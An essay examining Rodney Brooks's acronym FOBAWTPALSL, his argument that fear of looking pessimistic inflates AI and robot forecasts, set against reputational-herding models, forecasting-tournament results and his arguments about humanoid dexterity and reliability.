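# FOBAWTPALSL: Rodney Brooks on why people overstate how soon AI and robots will arrive

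## What the acronym means and where it came from

FOBAWTPALSL stands for "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later". The roboticist Rodney Brooks coined the acronym in late 2023 to help explain why so many people go along with inflated claims about artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. In his view, they don't want to be remembered for scoffing at something that later worked.

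Suppose a hospital manager visits a robotics company and watches a humanoid robot change the sheets on a bed. It does the job well, but she notices that the bed has no patient in it, the room has no clutter, and a man at the back never takes his hands off a game controller. She wonders whether he is steering the robot, but the other visitors are filming and the founder is beaming, so she doesn't ask. She tells her board the robot was impressive, because people may remember her as the manager who sneered at it if every hospital has one in five years, while nobody will remember that she kept quiet if none does.

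Brooks (2025) recalls seeing a similar robot at a cocktail party in March 2023. The humanoid stood behind the bar, making jokes and shakily mixing drinks, while a waiter some twenty feet away stared at it with her mouth open. When Brooks told her that a person was operating it from a distance, she said, "Thank God." The waiter seems to have believed the robot was acting on its own, whereas the hospital manager has doubts but doesn't voice them. Brooks's acronym names what stops her from speaking.

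The phrase combines two fears. One is being called wimpy, which colleagues can do immediately. The other is looking stupid later, which happens only if the technology succeeds. Brooks explained the fear at more length in *The Myth Buster*, a 2025 Newsweek interview. He said people don't want to hear "we showed you this and you pooh-poohed it", with the hint that anyone smarter would have seen it coming. As a result, he said, they don't bring enough judgment and precision to the claims in front of them. Brooks thus uses the same term for people who hide their doubts and people who never examine a claim closely enough to have any.

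He doesn't recommend pessimism as the cure. Rejecting AI, he told Newsweek, would be like saying "we're all going to be Amish".

### Brooks and his stake in the argument

Brooks taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1984 to 2010. He directed its AI Lab and then became founding director of the larger Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which designed robots to work beside people. In 2019 he started Robust AI with Anthony Jules. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) compares the company's robot, Carter, to a utility cart on wheels. Workers in warehouses and factories can push it by a force-sensitive handlebar or direct it with gestures.

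Brooks sells robots that are not humanoid. Expecting cheap humanoids in two years gives a warehouse owner a reason to put off buying carts and an investor a reason to put money elsewhere. Brooks is open about his position. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he writes that his company's robots work all over North America with no remote operators, and contrasts them with Waymo's robot taxis, which rely on remote staff who can give the cars commands. He also mocks "humanoid theater", meaning demonstrations in "homes" that are really movie sets with wide, clear walkways. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong. His complaints about AI hype are older than Robust AI, though he was in the robot business long before he made them.

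### The coinage

Every January 1, Brooks publishes a review of the forecasts he made in 2018. In the 2025 review, he wrote that he had coined the acronym in late 2023 for a talk at MIT on generative AI, and that it was perhaps too much of a mouthful to catch on.

The talk was very probably his keynote of November 28, 2023, on the opening day of MIT's Generative AI Week. MIT CSAIL's *MIT Generative AI Week* (2023) announced him as a speaker on where robotics and generative AI meet, so the place, subject and season all fit. The evidence is circumstantial, because MIT News' report of the speech, *What does the future hold for generative AI?*, doesn't mention the acronym. It does show Brooks making the surrounding argument. He warned that "Hype leads to hubris", hubris to conceit, and conceit to failure. He also said that people who expect generative AI to solve the world's problems and people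 who expect it only to create new ones both tend to overestimate it.

Brooks rejected the label "techno-pessimist" before the acronym existed. In January 2018, in the post that set out his dated forecasts, he called himself a "techno-realist" instead. Five years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) recalled that people had still accused him of pessimism. He now thought that some of his forecasts had been too optimistic, and that he too had reacted to the hype. In 2026 he wrote that he "got sucked into the hype" when he made his forecasts about humans on Mars. He doesn't attribute either lapse to fear.

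### Herds and hype waves

Brooks introduces his acronym as a companion to the much better-known FOMO, or fear of missing out, which is the worry that others will profit from something one stayed out of. He calls the two fears "human insecurities" and says that together they produce "herd-like behavior" on almost any topic. People rush to put money, effort or hope into marginal ideas once they become a little popular. His other example, besides AI, is the belief circulating in the United States when he was writing that foreign drones were invading the country's airspace.

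Brooks doesn't spell out how the two fears combine. The natural reading is that FOMO draws people in while the fear of looking stupid later keeps the doubters among them quiet, so newcomers hear mostly enthusiasm. He told Newsweek that it is like five-year-olds playing soccer, who will all go to the ball. He thinks people now herd faster than in earlier decades because social media and the hunt for advertising clicks spread every new story so quickly.

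To show that this keeps happening, Brooks lists hype cycles he has lived through. He included one such list in his MIT talk and had published a similar one eight months earlier in *What Will Transformers Transform?* The earlier list has some two dozen entries, each of which, Brooks writes, heralded the imminent arrival of human-level intelligence in machines. The first is an estimate by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that the computers of the 1960s were already powerful enough for general intelligence. Then come search algorithms, theorem proving by formal logic, fuzzy logic (which allows statements to be partly true) and knowledge-based systems, programs built on the stored knowledge of human experts, which were expected to revolutionise medicine. Later entries include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Watson, the IBM program that won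 the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was also expected to revolutionise medicine. The list ends with image generators and large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Several entries appear more than once. Self-driving cars are listed under 1987, 1997 and 2007. Chess appears twice and neural networks three times, as "volumes" 3, 4 and 5. The numbering starts at 3 because Brooks wasn't around for the first two.

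Much of this history is Brooks's own recollection, as he more or less admits, since most of the waves came when few people outside the field had heard of AI, and so few remember them. Watson is better documented. Brooks quotes the *New York Times* from the day after the program's victory, when IBM executives were talking of a voice-driven physician's assistant in perhaps 18 months. Doctors and health executives who knew of Brooks's position at MIT began asking him what would become of medicine. He told them it would stay much the same. In 2025 he remarked that one could find the same newspaper story about ChatGPT with the names changed.

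Brooks says that almost all of the technologies on this list had a lasting effect, though in forms that nobody had first imagined. Neural networks, for example, disappointed people more than once before they became the basis of today's AI. People can also be wrong about earlier technologies and still be right about the next one, an objection Brooks put to himself in March 2023. He asked whether, having been right to discount the earlier waves, he was now just matching a pattern, a "grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all", and answered "Perhaps". Brooks (2026) concedes more in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, where he credits neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with "tremendous success after success". He claims only that these successes may run out some day, as steam power ran out of new uses around 1900, and that nobody knows when.

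### What Brooks thinks hype costs

In his 2025 complaint about hype, Brooks argues that venture capital always goes to whatever promises an impossibly large payoff, so an untested idea with an enormous prize beats a tested one that could become a sustainable business. Hype also leads young researchers to take up the fashionable topic, even when it is "sort of dumb", because they don't want to seem old-fashioned. And it changes what people think they need to study to have good career prospects. The researchers' case comes closest to the fear in the acronym, since they are protecting how they look to others.

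He had made much the same complaint in the 2023 keynote. MIT News reports that his biggest worries about generative AI were that researchers would throw away decades of good work that was nearing a breakthrough, and that a generation of engineers would forget that other kinds of software exist. He was less worried about machines surpassing human intelligence. Two years later he told Newsweek that the rush to LLMs might lead people to abandon "the hundred other things" they had been working on, some of which were close to succeeding.

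The best support for this worry is the history of neural networks, the technology now in fashion. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks traces them from the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943, through a workable standard form in 1960, to the image-labelling successes of 2012 and the LLMs of the following decade. He notes that people declared the approach dead many times, but a few brave or stubborn researchers kept working on it. If they had all switched to whatever was popular, LLMs would not exist today.

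Brooks is persuasive about the value of unfashionable work, but less so about the size of the damage from hype. Neural networks survived decades of enthusiasm for other approaches, and he gives no figures for the money or talent that hype diverts today. Hype would also do the same harm whatever caused it. A sound company that can't raise money is equally badly off whether investors were greedy or frightened. So even if Brooks is right about all of these harms, they don't show that fear causes the hype.

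### Fear, greed, belief and salesmanship

Four people might say in public that the bed-making robot from the earlier example will be in every hospital within three years.

One is an investor who hasn't decided whether the robot works but remembers turning down a company that later made a rival fund rich. Her motive is FOMO, because she is afraid of missing a gain. She would want a share of the company even if nobody ever learned she had seen the demonstration.

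The professor of robotics standing next to her owns no shares and wants none. He knows that a bed with a frail patient in it is a far harder problem than an empty one, and privately he would guess fifteen years. But a journalist is asking, his younger colleagues are thrilled, and he has no wish to be the old man in the anecdote about how the experts laughed. He says three. This is the fear of looking stupid later, and what he stands to lose is face. On an anonymous questionnaire he would probably write fifteen. (If the fear had worked on him earlier, so that he never thought about the patient at all, the questionnaire would show nothing.)

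The engineer who built the robot estimates three years because she believes it. She says the same at home, and has turned down a safer job because of it. She may be badly wrong, but the cause would be poor reasoning rather than a lack of courage. Brooks is harsh about extreme cases of such sincerity. In the essay on time scales, he writes of "delusional people who really believe things that they say", even when physics rules those things out.

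When a chief executive is trying to close a funding round, his forecast is sales talk, whether or not he believes it. Brooks has a pun for people like him, "hype-notists", who manipulate capital markets through their promises. As an example, he writes that Tesla presented cars and humanoid robots as autonomous at a 2024 event while people were operating all of them remotely. The chief executive, like the professor, might give a more cautious forecast anonymously, so anonymity alone can't distinguish the two. They differ in their financial motives, because the chief executive would have no reason to exaggerate without a company to sell, whereas the professor never had a financial reason to.

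People seldom have only one of these motives. Professors start companies, as Brooks did, and chief executives often come to believe their own forecasts. A listener who hears only "three years" can't tell which motive produced the forecast. Brooks has not always distinguished between the motives either. In January 2025 he described the majority of "the technology and prognosticator class" as "deeply driven by FOBAWTPALSL", but offered no evidence about what any of them privately thought. In his August 2026 essay on time scales, he blamed sincere believers and market manipulators and did not mention the fear.

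## Does the fear of looking stupid explain inflated forecasts?

Brooks gives a diagnosis rather than a worked-out argument. He names the fear, says that it makes people herd, and moves on to examples without explaining how a private worry becomes a public forecast. His reasoning seems to need at least four steps:

1. A doubter who turns out to be wrong loses more standing than an enthusiast who turns out to be wrong.
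2. People who sense this keep their doubts to themselves.
3. The opinions people voice are therefore rosier than the opinions they hold.
4. Other people take the voiced opinions as evidence and follow them.

The fear of looking stupid inflates forecasts mainly because forecasters lose more reputation for wrongly doubting a technology than for wrongly endorsing it. Suppose a journalist asks a forecaster for a yes or no on whether a technology will arrive within five years, and he privately gives it a 20% chance. In this invented example, he would lose 10 units of reputation for wrongly saying no, 1 unit for wrongly saying yes, and nothing for being right. If he says no, he has a 20% chance of losing 10 units, an expected loss of 2.0. If he says yes, he has an 80% chance of losing 1 unit, an expected loss of 0.8. So he says yes, even though he thinks there is an 80% chance that the technology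 won't arrive in time.

More generally, if he puts the probability at p, his expected embarrassment is 10p if he doubts and 1 − p if he endorses. Endorsing is less embarrassing on average whenever p is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

If wrongly saying yes is ten times as embarrassing as wrongly saying no, the threshold for saying yes rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and a forecaster who thinks the technology 80% likely will say no. Concern for reputation can therefore produce too much doubt as easily as too much enthusiasm, so Brooks has to show that wrongly saying no is the more embarrassing mistake. The effect should also be weaker when people can answer with a percentage, because nobody can say afterwards that "20%" was flatly wrong.

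### Copying to protect a reputation

Economists had a version of this idea long before Brooks. John Maynard Keynes wrote in the *General Theory* (1936) that failing conventionally is better for a reputation than succeeding unconventionally. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) built a formal model of this idea, in which managers copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know, a behavior economists call reputational herding.

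In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each gets a private hint about whether the investment will turn out well or badly. Smart managers get informative hints and dumb managers get noise, but neither manager knows which kind he is. Both care only about how able future employers will think they are, and employers judge by the decisions and the outcome. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to get the same hint. In her lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda describes smart managers as seeing "a piece of the same truth".

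Two managers who disagree therefore both look less smart. If the second manager's hint contradicts the first manager's decision, the second does better to ignore the hint and copy the decision. If the investment then fails, they share the blame.

A decade later, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that smart managers' hints need to be linked in this way only in a special case. Suppose everyone starts out thinking a project is 60% likely to succeed, and hints are right 70% of the time. The first manager gets a good hint and invests, which raises the estimate to about 78%. The second gets a bad hint, which cancels the good one and brings his estimate back to 60%. If employers assumed his decision reflected his hint, they would think better of him when it matched the outcome. Success is still more likely than failure, so he invests too. If a failure would lose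 twice as much as a success would gain, he invests even though he expects to lose his investors' money.

This lends Brooks some support, because it shows that sensible people can suppress what they know without anyone bribing or fooling them. But it doesn't explain why forecasts should be too optimistic. In Scharfstein and Stein's version, the second manager copies a refusal as readily as an investment, so the direction of the herding depends on who goes first. With a new technology, the first to speak is often a company with something to announce. Reputational herding could then spread the company's optimism even if being wrong damaged the reputations of doubters and enthusiasts equally.

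*The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes conditions under which fund managers with good reputations act on their own information while those with poor reputations follow the crowd. If something similar holds for AI, the fear of looking stupid should most affect people who have not yet established a reputation.

### Cars, Watson and radiologists

Brooks's favourite example is a table of forecasts that car-industry executives made around 2017. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), carmakers and ride-hailing firms such as Uber were then predicting self-driving cars by 2022 at the latest. The table also includes some later dates, such as Jaguar Land Rover's promise of full autonomy by 2024. In January 2025, Brooks reported that none of the forecasts due by then had come true, and that some of the companies had withdrawn theirs.

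Whether anyone has since achieved full autonomy depends on how it is defined. Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat and describes its technology as "always in control from pickup to destination", the Arizona Daily Star reports. Brooks disputes this because the cars sometimes need help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the replies came late and stationary cars blocked intersections. The carmakers missed their own dates even if Waymo's service counts as full autonomy.

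The table also suggests that forecasters suffer little for being too optimistic. By Brooks's count, 2024 was the eleventh year in a row in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised full self-driving for the following year, and he still runs the company. But Musk and the other executives had cars, shares or rides to sell, so their forecasts can be explained without a fear of looking stupid.

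IBM's promises for Watson in 2011 are similar. A professor of clinical medicine at Columbia University who was working with IBM on its physician's assistant said that tools like Watson would make medical schools reconsider what they wanted students to do. Doctors and health executives turned to Brooks for reassurance. They knew far more about medicine than IBM's programmers did, but a television quiz and some confident publicity had unsettled them. Their reaction is good evidence that people treat the optimism others express as information, but it doesn't show whether any of them were afraid to disagree.

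Brooks's third example is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would be better than them within five years. Brooks replied in 2025 that this hadn't happened in five years or since, and that the world needed more radiologists than ever. He added that radiologists use deep learning to see things they would otherwise miss. Radiologists still have their jobs in 2026, so Hinton's advice to stop training them was badly wrong.

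Hinton's case doesn't fit the fear explanation well. He was already among the most respected people in his field, so he had less reason than most to follow a crowd, and he seems to have believed what he said. Brooks was still quoting Hinton's mistaken forecast more than eight years later, but it didn't stop him from winning a Nobel Prize in 2024.

All three examples concern people who made bold claims, but the fear is supposed to act mainly on people who hear such claims and then repeat them or let them pass. Brooks has much less evidence about this second group. He also does not show that Hinton or any of the executives privately doubted what they said.

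### Forecasters who expected too little

If the fear were as widespread as Brooks thinks, people who forecast AI should usually be too early. Several panels have been too late.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or other fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*, the experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts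 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The AI experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

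A defender of Brooks could say that a tournament removes the fear of looking stupid, because people give probabilities, aren't talking to journalists, and are rewarded for accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that for distant questions the 2022 tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That might encourage forecasters to agree with each other, but probably not with headlines. So perhaps the panels show what people think when they aren't afraid of seeming pessimistic. If so, their forecasts about mathematics were far too pessimistic, and anyone whom fear had made more optimistic would have been closer to the truth.

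A better defence is that Brooks mostly objects to forecasts about deployment at scale, which is a long way from passing a test. The results of a survey about 2025 make this defence harder to maintain for software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They predicted most of the test scores well, expecting for instance 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems where the best result was 40.7%. But even this unusually enthusiastic group underestimated how much customers would pay, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

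The evidence supports Brooks better on machines that have to work in the physical world. The 2022 panel that underestimated progress in AI overestimated progress in climate technology. Its experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and its superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. A general fear of seeming pessimistic does not explain why the same people expected too little of software and too much of carbon capture, but the errors of reasoning discussed in the next section might.

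In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about a much broader kind of AI, one that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

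People afraid of looking like pessimists would be unlikely to choose 2050. The panel may still prove too cautious. It also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Other explanations for the same forecasts

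Money and sincere belief can explain most of Brooks's examples. Even someone who privately knows better may have a financial reason to go along with an inflated forecast. In *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (1996), Brandenburger and Polak showed that managers who care about today's share price may make the choice the stock market favours, even when their own better information supports a different one.

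People can also herd because they are trying to learn from one another. A hospital manager who sees forty other hospitals order a bed-making robot may reasonably conclude that they know something she doesn't. But if most of them ordered it for the same reason, their orders contain very little information. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, model an economy in which investors watch one another in this way. The model produces booms and busts around technologies that turn out to be unproductive, even though no one in it worries about looking foolish.

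Brooks could best reply that these explanations cover people who are selling something or believe the forecasts, but not people who doubt them and have nothing to gain. They don't account for the robotics professor who privately expects a technology to take fifteen years but publicly says three. That is a fair reply, but it narrows his theory, because fear would then help inflated claims survive while other motives produced most of them.

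Optimism also may not always be the safer choice. Epoch AI's author says economists often accuse him of being a "technologist" who overestimates his own technology. Among such critics, it may be more embarrassing to seem gullible, or alarmist if the forecast is frightening. Some people who publish forecasts under their own names have also been willing to move their dates later, even when that was unfashionable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

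Even people selling robots sometimes volunteer their doubts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story about a humanoid-robot summit where one founder after another tried to calm expectations. He takes this as a sign that the hype is fading. It also fits reputational herding, since founders can express doubt much more safely once others have done so.

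Brooks could answer that a mistake is more embarrassing in front of some audiences than others, and that he was writing about technologists and professional forecasters. But he would then need to say in advance which embarrassment people fear more in front of each audience. Otherwise the theory can explain any forecast, including those that turn out too cautious.

Another objection is that a person's motive for saying something doesn't show that it's false. A frightened forecaster may be right by accident. But his motive does affect how much a listener can learn from him. The forecaster in the earlier example says yes to anything he thinks more than 9% likely, so his yes could mean that he thinks it's a long shot or nearly certain. Even if ten equally frightened colleagues agreed with him, a listener should give their agreement little weight and look at the technology itself, which might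 turn out to be excellent. She should also judge Brooks's arguments about humanoids on their merits, because having robots of his own to sell doesn't make them any worse.

### Separating the fear from its rivals

The most direct test would be to ask the same people for two forecasts, one anonymous and one that a newspaper will print under their names. Researchers would randomise the order of the forecasts and record each person's seniority and financial stake in AI.

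Sincere believers should give much the same date whether or not they sign their forecasts. If Brooks is right, people with nothing to sell should give earlier dates when they sign, especially if they are junior, and this gap should shrink or reverse when they know their readers are sceptics. A financial stake could produce a similar gap, but mainly among the people who have one. People who treat others' forecasts as evidence would give the same date signed or unsigned, but would change it after seeing those forecasts.

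No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI. Comparing technology executives' claims with a panel's median forecasts is no substitute, because the executives and panellists are different people with different information and different things to sell.

Even a good experiment of this kind would miss people whom fear had stopped from examining the claim, since they would have no private doubt to report. To find them, researchers could pay some participants to investigate a demonstration before forecasting and leave others with their first impressions. If those who investigated gave later dates, it would show that a lack of scrutiny inflates forecasts. The researchers would still need to learn whether fear, or only a lack of time, had kept the others from looking.

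## The errors of reasoning behind the forecasts

Fear can keep doubters quiet, but many people who repeat inflated claims believe them. Six years before he coined his acronym, Brooks (2017) published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which describes seven mistakes that lead people to expect too much of AI too soon. He published an edited version a month later in *MIT Technology Review* as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

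The two explanations fit together if the mistakes lead people to believe an inflated claim and the fear stops those who know better from correcting them. In the bed-making robot example, the visitors filming it might assume that a machine able to make an empty bed will soon look after the patient in it. The hospital manager suspects they're wrong but doesn't tell them. Brooks himself never gives the mistakes and the fear these separate roles. In January 2025, he accused people of "fundamental errors in understanding the technologies" and blamed the fear in the next sentence.

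### The seven mistakes

Brooks bases one of the mistakes on the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS, which the US military wanted for placing bombs and repeatedly came close to cancelling. It now helps keep the electrical grid running.

Another mistake comes from what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called "suitcase words", such as "learn", which have many meanings. People who hear that a program has learned to play Go may assume that it learned as a person would and could cope with a slight change to the rules. Brooks also warns against "Hollywood scenarios", in which one new technology arrives in a world that is otherwise the same. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, for example, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper.

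The remaining four are mistaking performance for competence, treating unexplained technology as magic, assuming that progress is exponential, and expecting new technology to spread quickly. Brooks returned to these in January 2025 because he thought they were driving the hype about LLMs and humanoid robots.

People judge one another's competence from small samples of performance. If a stranger gives sensible directions, it's reasonable to also ask her how to pay on the bus. Brooks thinks this habit misleads people about machines. In 2017 a program could correctly label a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park, but it couldn't answer questions about what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. Chatbots can now answer both questions, so the example is out of date, but one impressive feat still reveals less about a machine's other abilities than about a person's.

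To explain the mistake about magic, Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton in the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge. The phone plays church music and shows Newton his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had discovered what white light is made of, but he couldn't have explained the screen, so he would have no idea what the phone couldn't do. He might expect it to run forever without charging, as a prism does, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks says people make the same mistake when they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful AI will be, a claim nobody can refute because the technology has no known limits.

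But Newton might also have underestimated the phone. Brooks asks whether Newton would have realised that it could reach people anywhere in the world. Not knowing how something works is a reason to be unsure both of what it can do and of what it can't. Brooks admits that "we do not really understand" why LLMs can do what they do, so he should be less sure about their limits too.

### Why motors are not like chips

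The number of components on a computer chip doubled every year or two for about fifty years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Brooks says it could last so long because a chip only has to detect whether a current is present to tell a 1 from a 0, and the currents used in the 1960s were vastly larger than necessary. Engineers could halve them repeatedly without changing the result.

A motor needs a certain amount of force and energy to move a weight, however clever its design. In January 2025, Brooks thought engineers might halve the size of a robot's motors once without reducing what it can lift, but certainly not twice. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a slightly more generous estimate from Brooks that physical systems may be four times larger than necessary and that prices might eventually fall to a quarter.

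Factories can learn to make the same motor more cheaply, so its size doesn't completely determine its price. Brooks replies that car makers have mass-produced engines for a century without engines becoming exponentially cheaper. This is a good answer to anyone who expects robot prices to fall the way chip prices did. But a humanoid may not need to become a thousand times cheaper to change a business. If one cost $100,000, the fourfold cut that Brooks allows would reduce the price to $25,000, less than many American warehouse workers earn in a year. Its ability to do their work would then matter more than its price.

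Even truly exponential growth can stop when customers have as much as they need. Brooks found that the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year between 2003 and 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Had that continued, a 2017 iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best one held 128, because people could already carry all their music.

### Slow deployment

Brooks's favourite example of slow deployment is the internet's move to a new addressing system. The old version, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people on Earth (Brooks says two billion addresses, which is too low). Its replacement, IPv6, has more than 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Brooks told Newsweek that the changeover was supposed to run from 2001 to 2003, but IPv4 still carried over half of internet traffic in 2024.

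Brooks also gives physical examples of how slowly technology changes. The US Air Force expects to keep flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040. Many factories run on a type of controller that dates from 1968 and imitates even older electrical relays, and one manufacturer told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls that in 1985 he and a group in Toulouse independently worked out how a robot could correct its map when it recognised a place it had already visited. The method took about thirty years to start becoming practical.

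IPv6 is an unusually favourable example for Brooks's argument about slow adoption, because network operators found ways for many devices to share an old address, and a company that switched gained little until others did too. An office worker can start using a chatbot right away, without waiting for anyone else.

### Humanoids and the sense of touch

Brooks sees all four mistakes in the enthusiasm for humanoid robots. His "first law of robotics" is that a robot's appearance sets expectations about what it can do. A humanoid looks like a person, so people expect it to be as capable as one before they have seen it do anything. They then see no limit to what it might learn, expect its price to fall as chip prices have, and imagine one in every home within a few years.

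Brooks makes his fullest argument about hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He points out that humanoids are supposed to take over people's jobs without anyone having to rearrange the workplace, so they need to handle objects about as well as people do. Figure and Tesla, two companies building humanoids, planned to teach them by training neural networks on videos of people using their hands. The plan seemed reasonable because neural networks had already learned from huge collections of examples to recognise speech and images and to produce language.

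Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data carefully in all of those cases. For speech, they split the sound into frequency bands, using methods developed to compress voices for telephone lines. For language, they cut text into words and pieces of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back, and video doesn't capture it.

Brooks illustrates how much touch matters with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long, although she could still see what she was doing. The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.

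Brooks also doubts that the companies are teaching robots the right thing. They generally train a robot to turn what its sensors detect at each moment directly into a movement, but he thinks people sometimes follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

One reader objected in the comments that a woman born without a sense of touch holds down a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory job demands. Another reader recalled that sceptics once thought machines could never master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks concedes in the essay that LLMs surprised everyone on this point, so a missing sense does not prove that learning will fail. But LLMs had an internet full of text to learn from, as the same reader noted, and nobody has that much data about hands.

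A third reader suggested that other sensors could make up for a lack of touch. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary colour cameras. His claim is therefore much narrower than the title of his essay. He would still have been right about video if a company added better sensors next year and its robots became dexterous.

Figure has since reported a result that bears on the dispute. In September 2026, the company said its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without its data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The data clearly helped, but the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and Brooks's essay had already named towels as something a robot can fold without touch. His colleague Benjie Holson explains there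 that a simple pinch is enough and that being off by a centimetre or more does no harm. Holson's own challenges for humanoids, which include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, would test the argument better.

### Safety and paid work

Brooks also thinks full-sized walking humanoids are dangerous to stand near, and he advises people to stay three metres away. These robots keep their balance by pumping energy into their legs very quickly, and if they still fall, that energy goes into flailing metal. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so people can't infer much about large humanoids from small ones that seem safe. (The larger robot also has twice as far to fall, so the energy of its fall is sixteen times as great.)

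Someone writing on behalf of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that Digit already works behind barriers, as many industrial robots do. They called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure "a conservative timeline". Brooks answered, "Please don't hold your breath". Counted from the reply, the 24 months won't end before September 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026) reports that Agility unveiled a new model in September 2026, weighing 129 kilograms and designed to move loads alongside employees. The design is a step towards working outside an enclosure, but Agility still has to show that people can work safely beside the robot.

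Humanoids have also started doing useful factory work. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's latest model sorts parts into carts in the order the assembly line needs them, as Sergeev reports in *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (2026). Brooks's complaint in January 2026 that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work is therefore out of date. His larger claim has held up better. *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (eWeek, 2026) describes BMW as expanding its testing, which is well short of deployment at scale, and a 2026 Carscoops headline reads *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly.

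### Ten years for every nine

A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has "three nines" of reliability. In his third law of robotics, Brooks claims that reaching this level at low cost takes at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration, and that each further nine takes ten more years. He says real work needs four, five or six nines. The table applies his rule to a robot that attempts 1,000 tasks a day.

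| Years after the demonstration (at least) | Success rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 1 day |
| 20 | 99.99% | 10 days |
| 30 | 99.999% | 100 days |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 1,000 days |

By this rule, a household robot that succeeds 56% of the time is decades away from being dependable. The rule is the judgement of Brooks, who has built and sold many robots. He doesn't derive it or test it against a list of robots.

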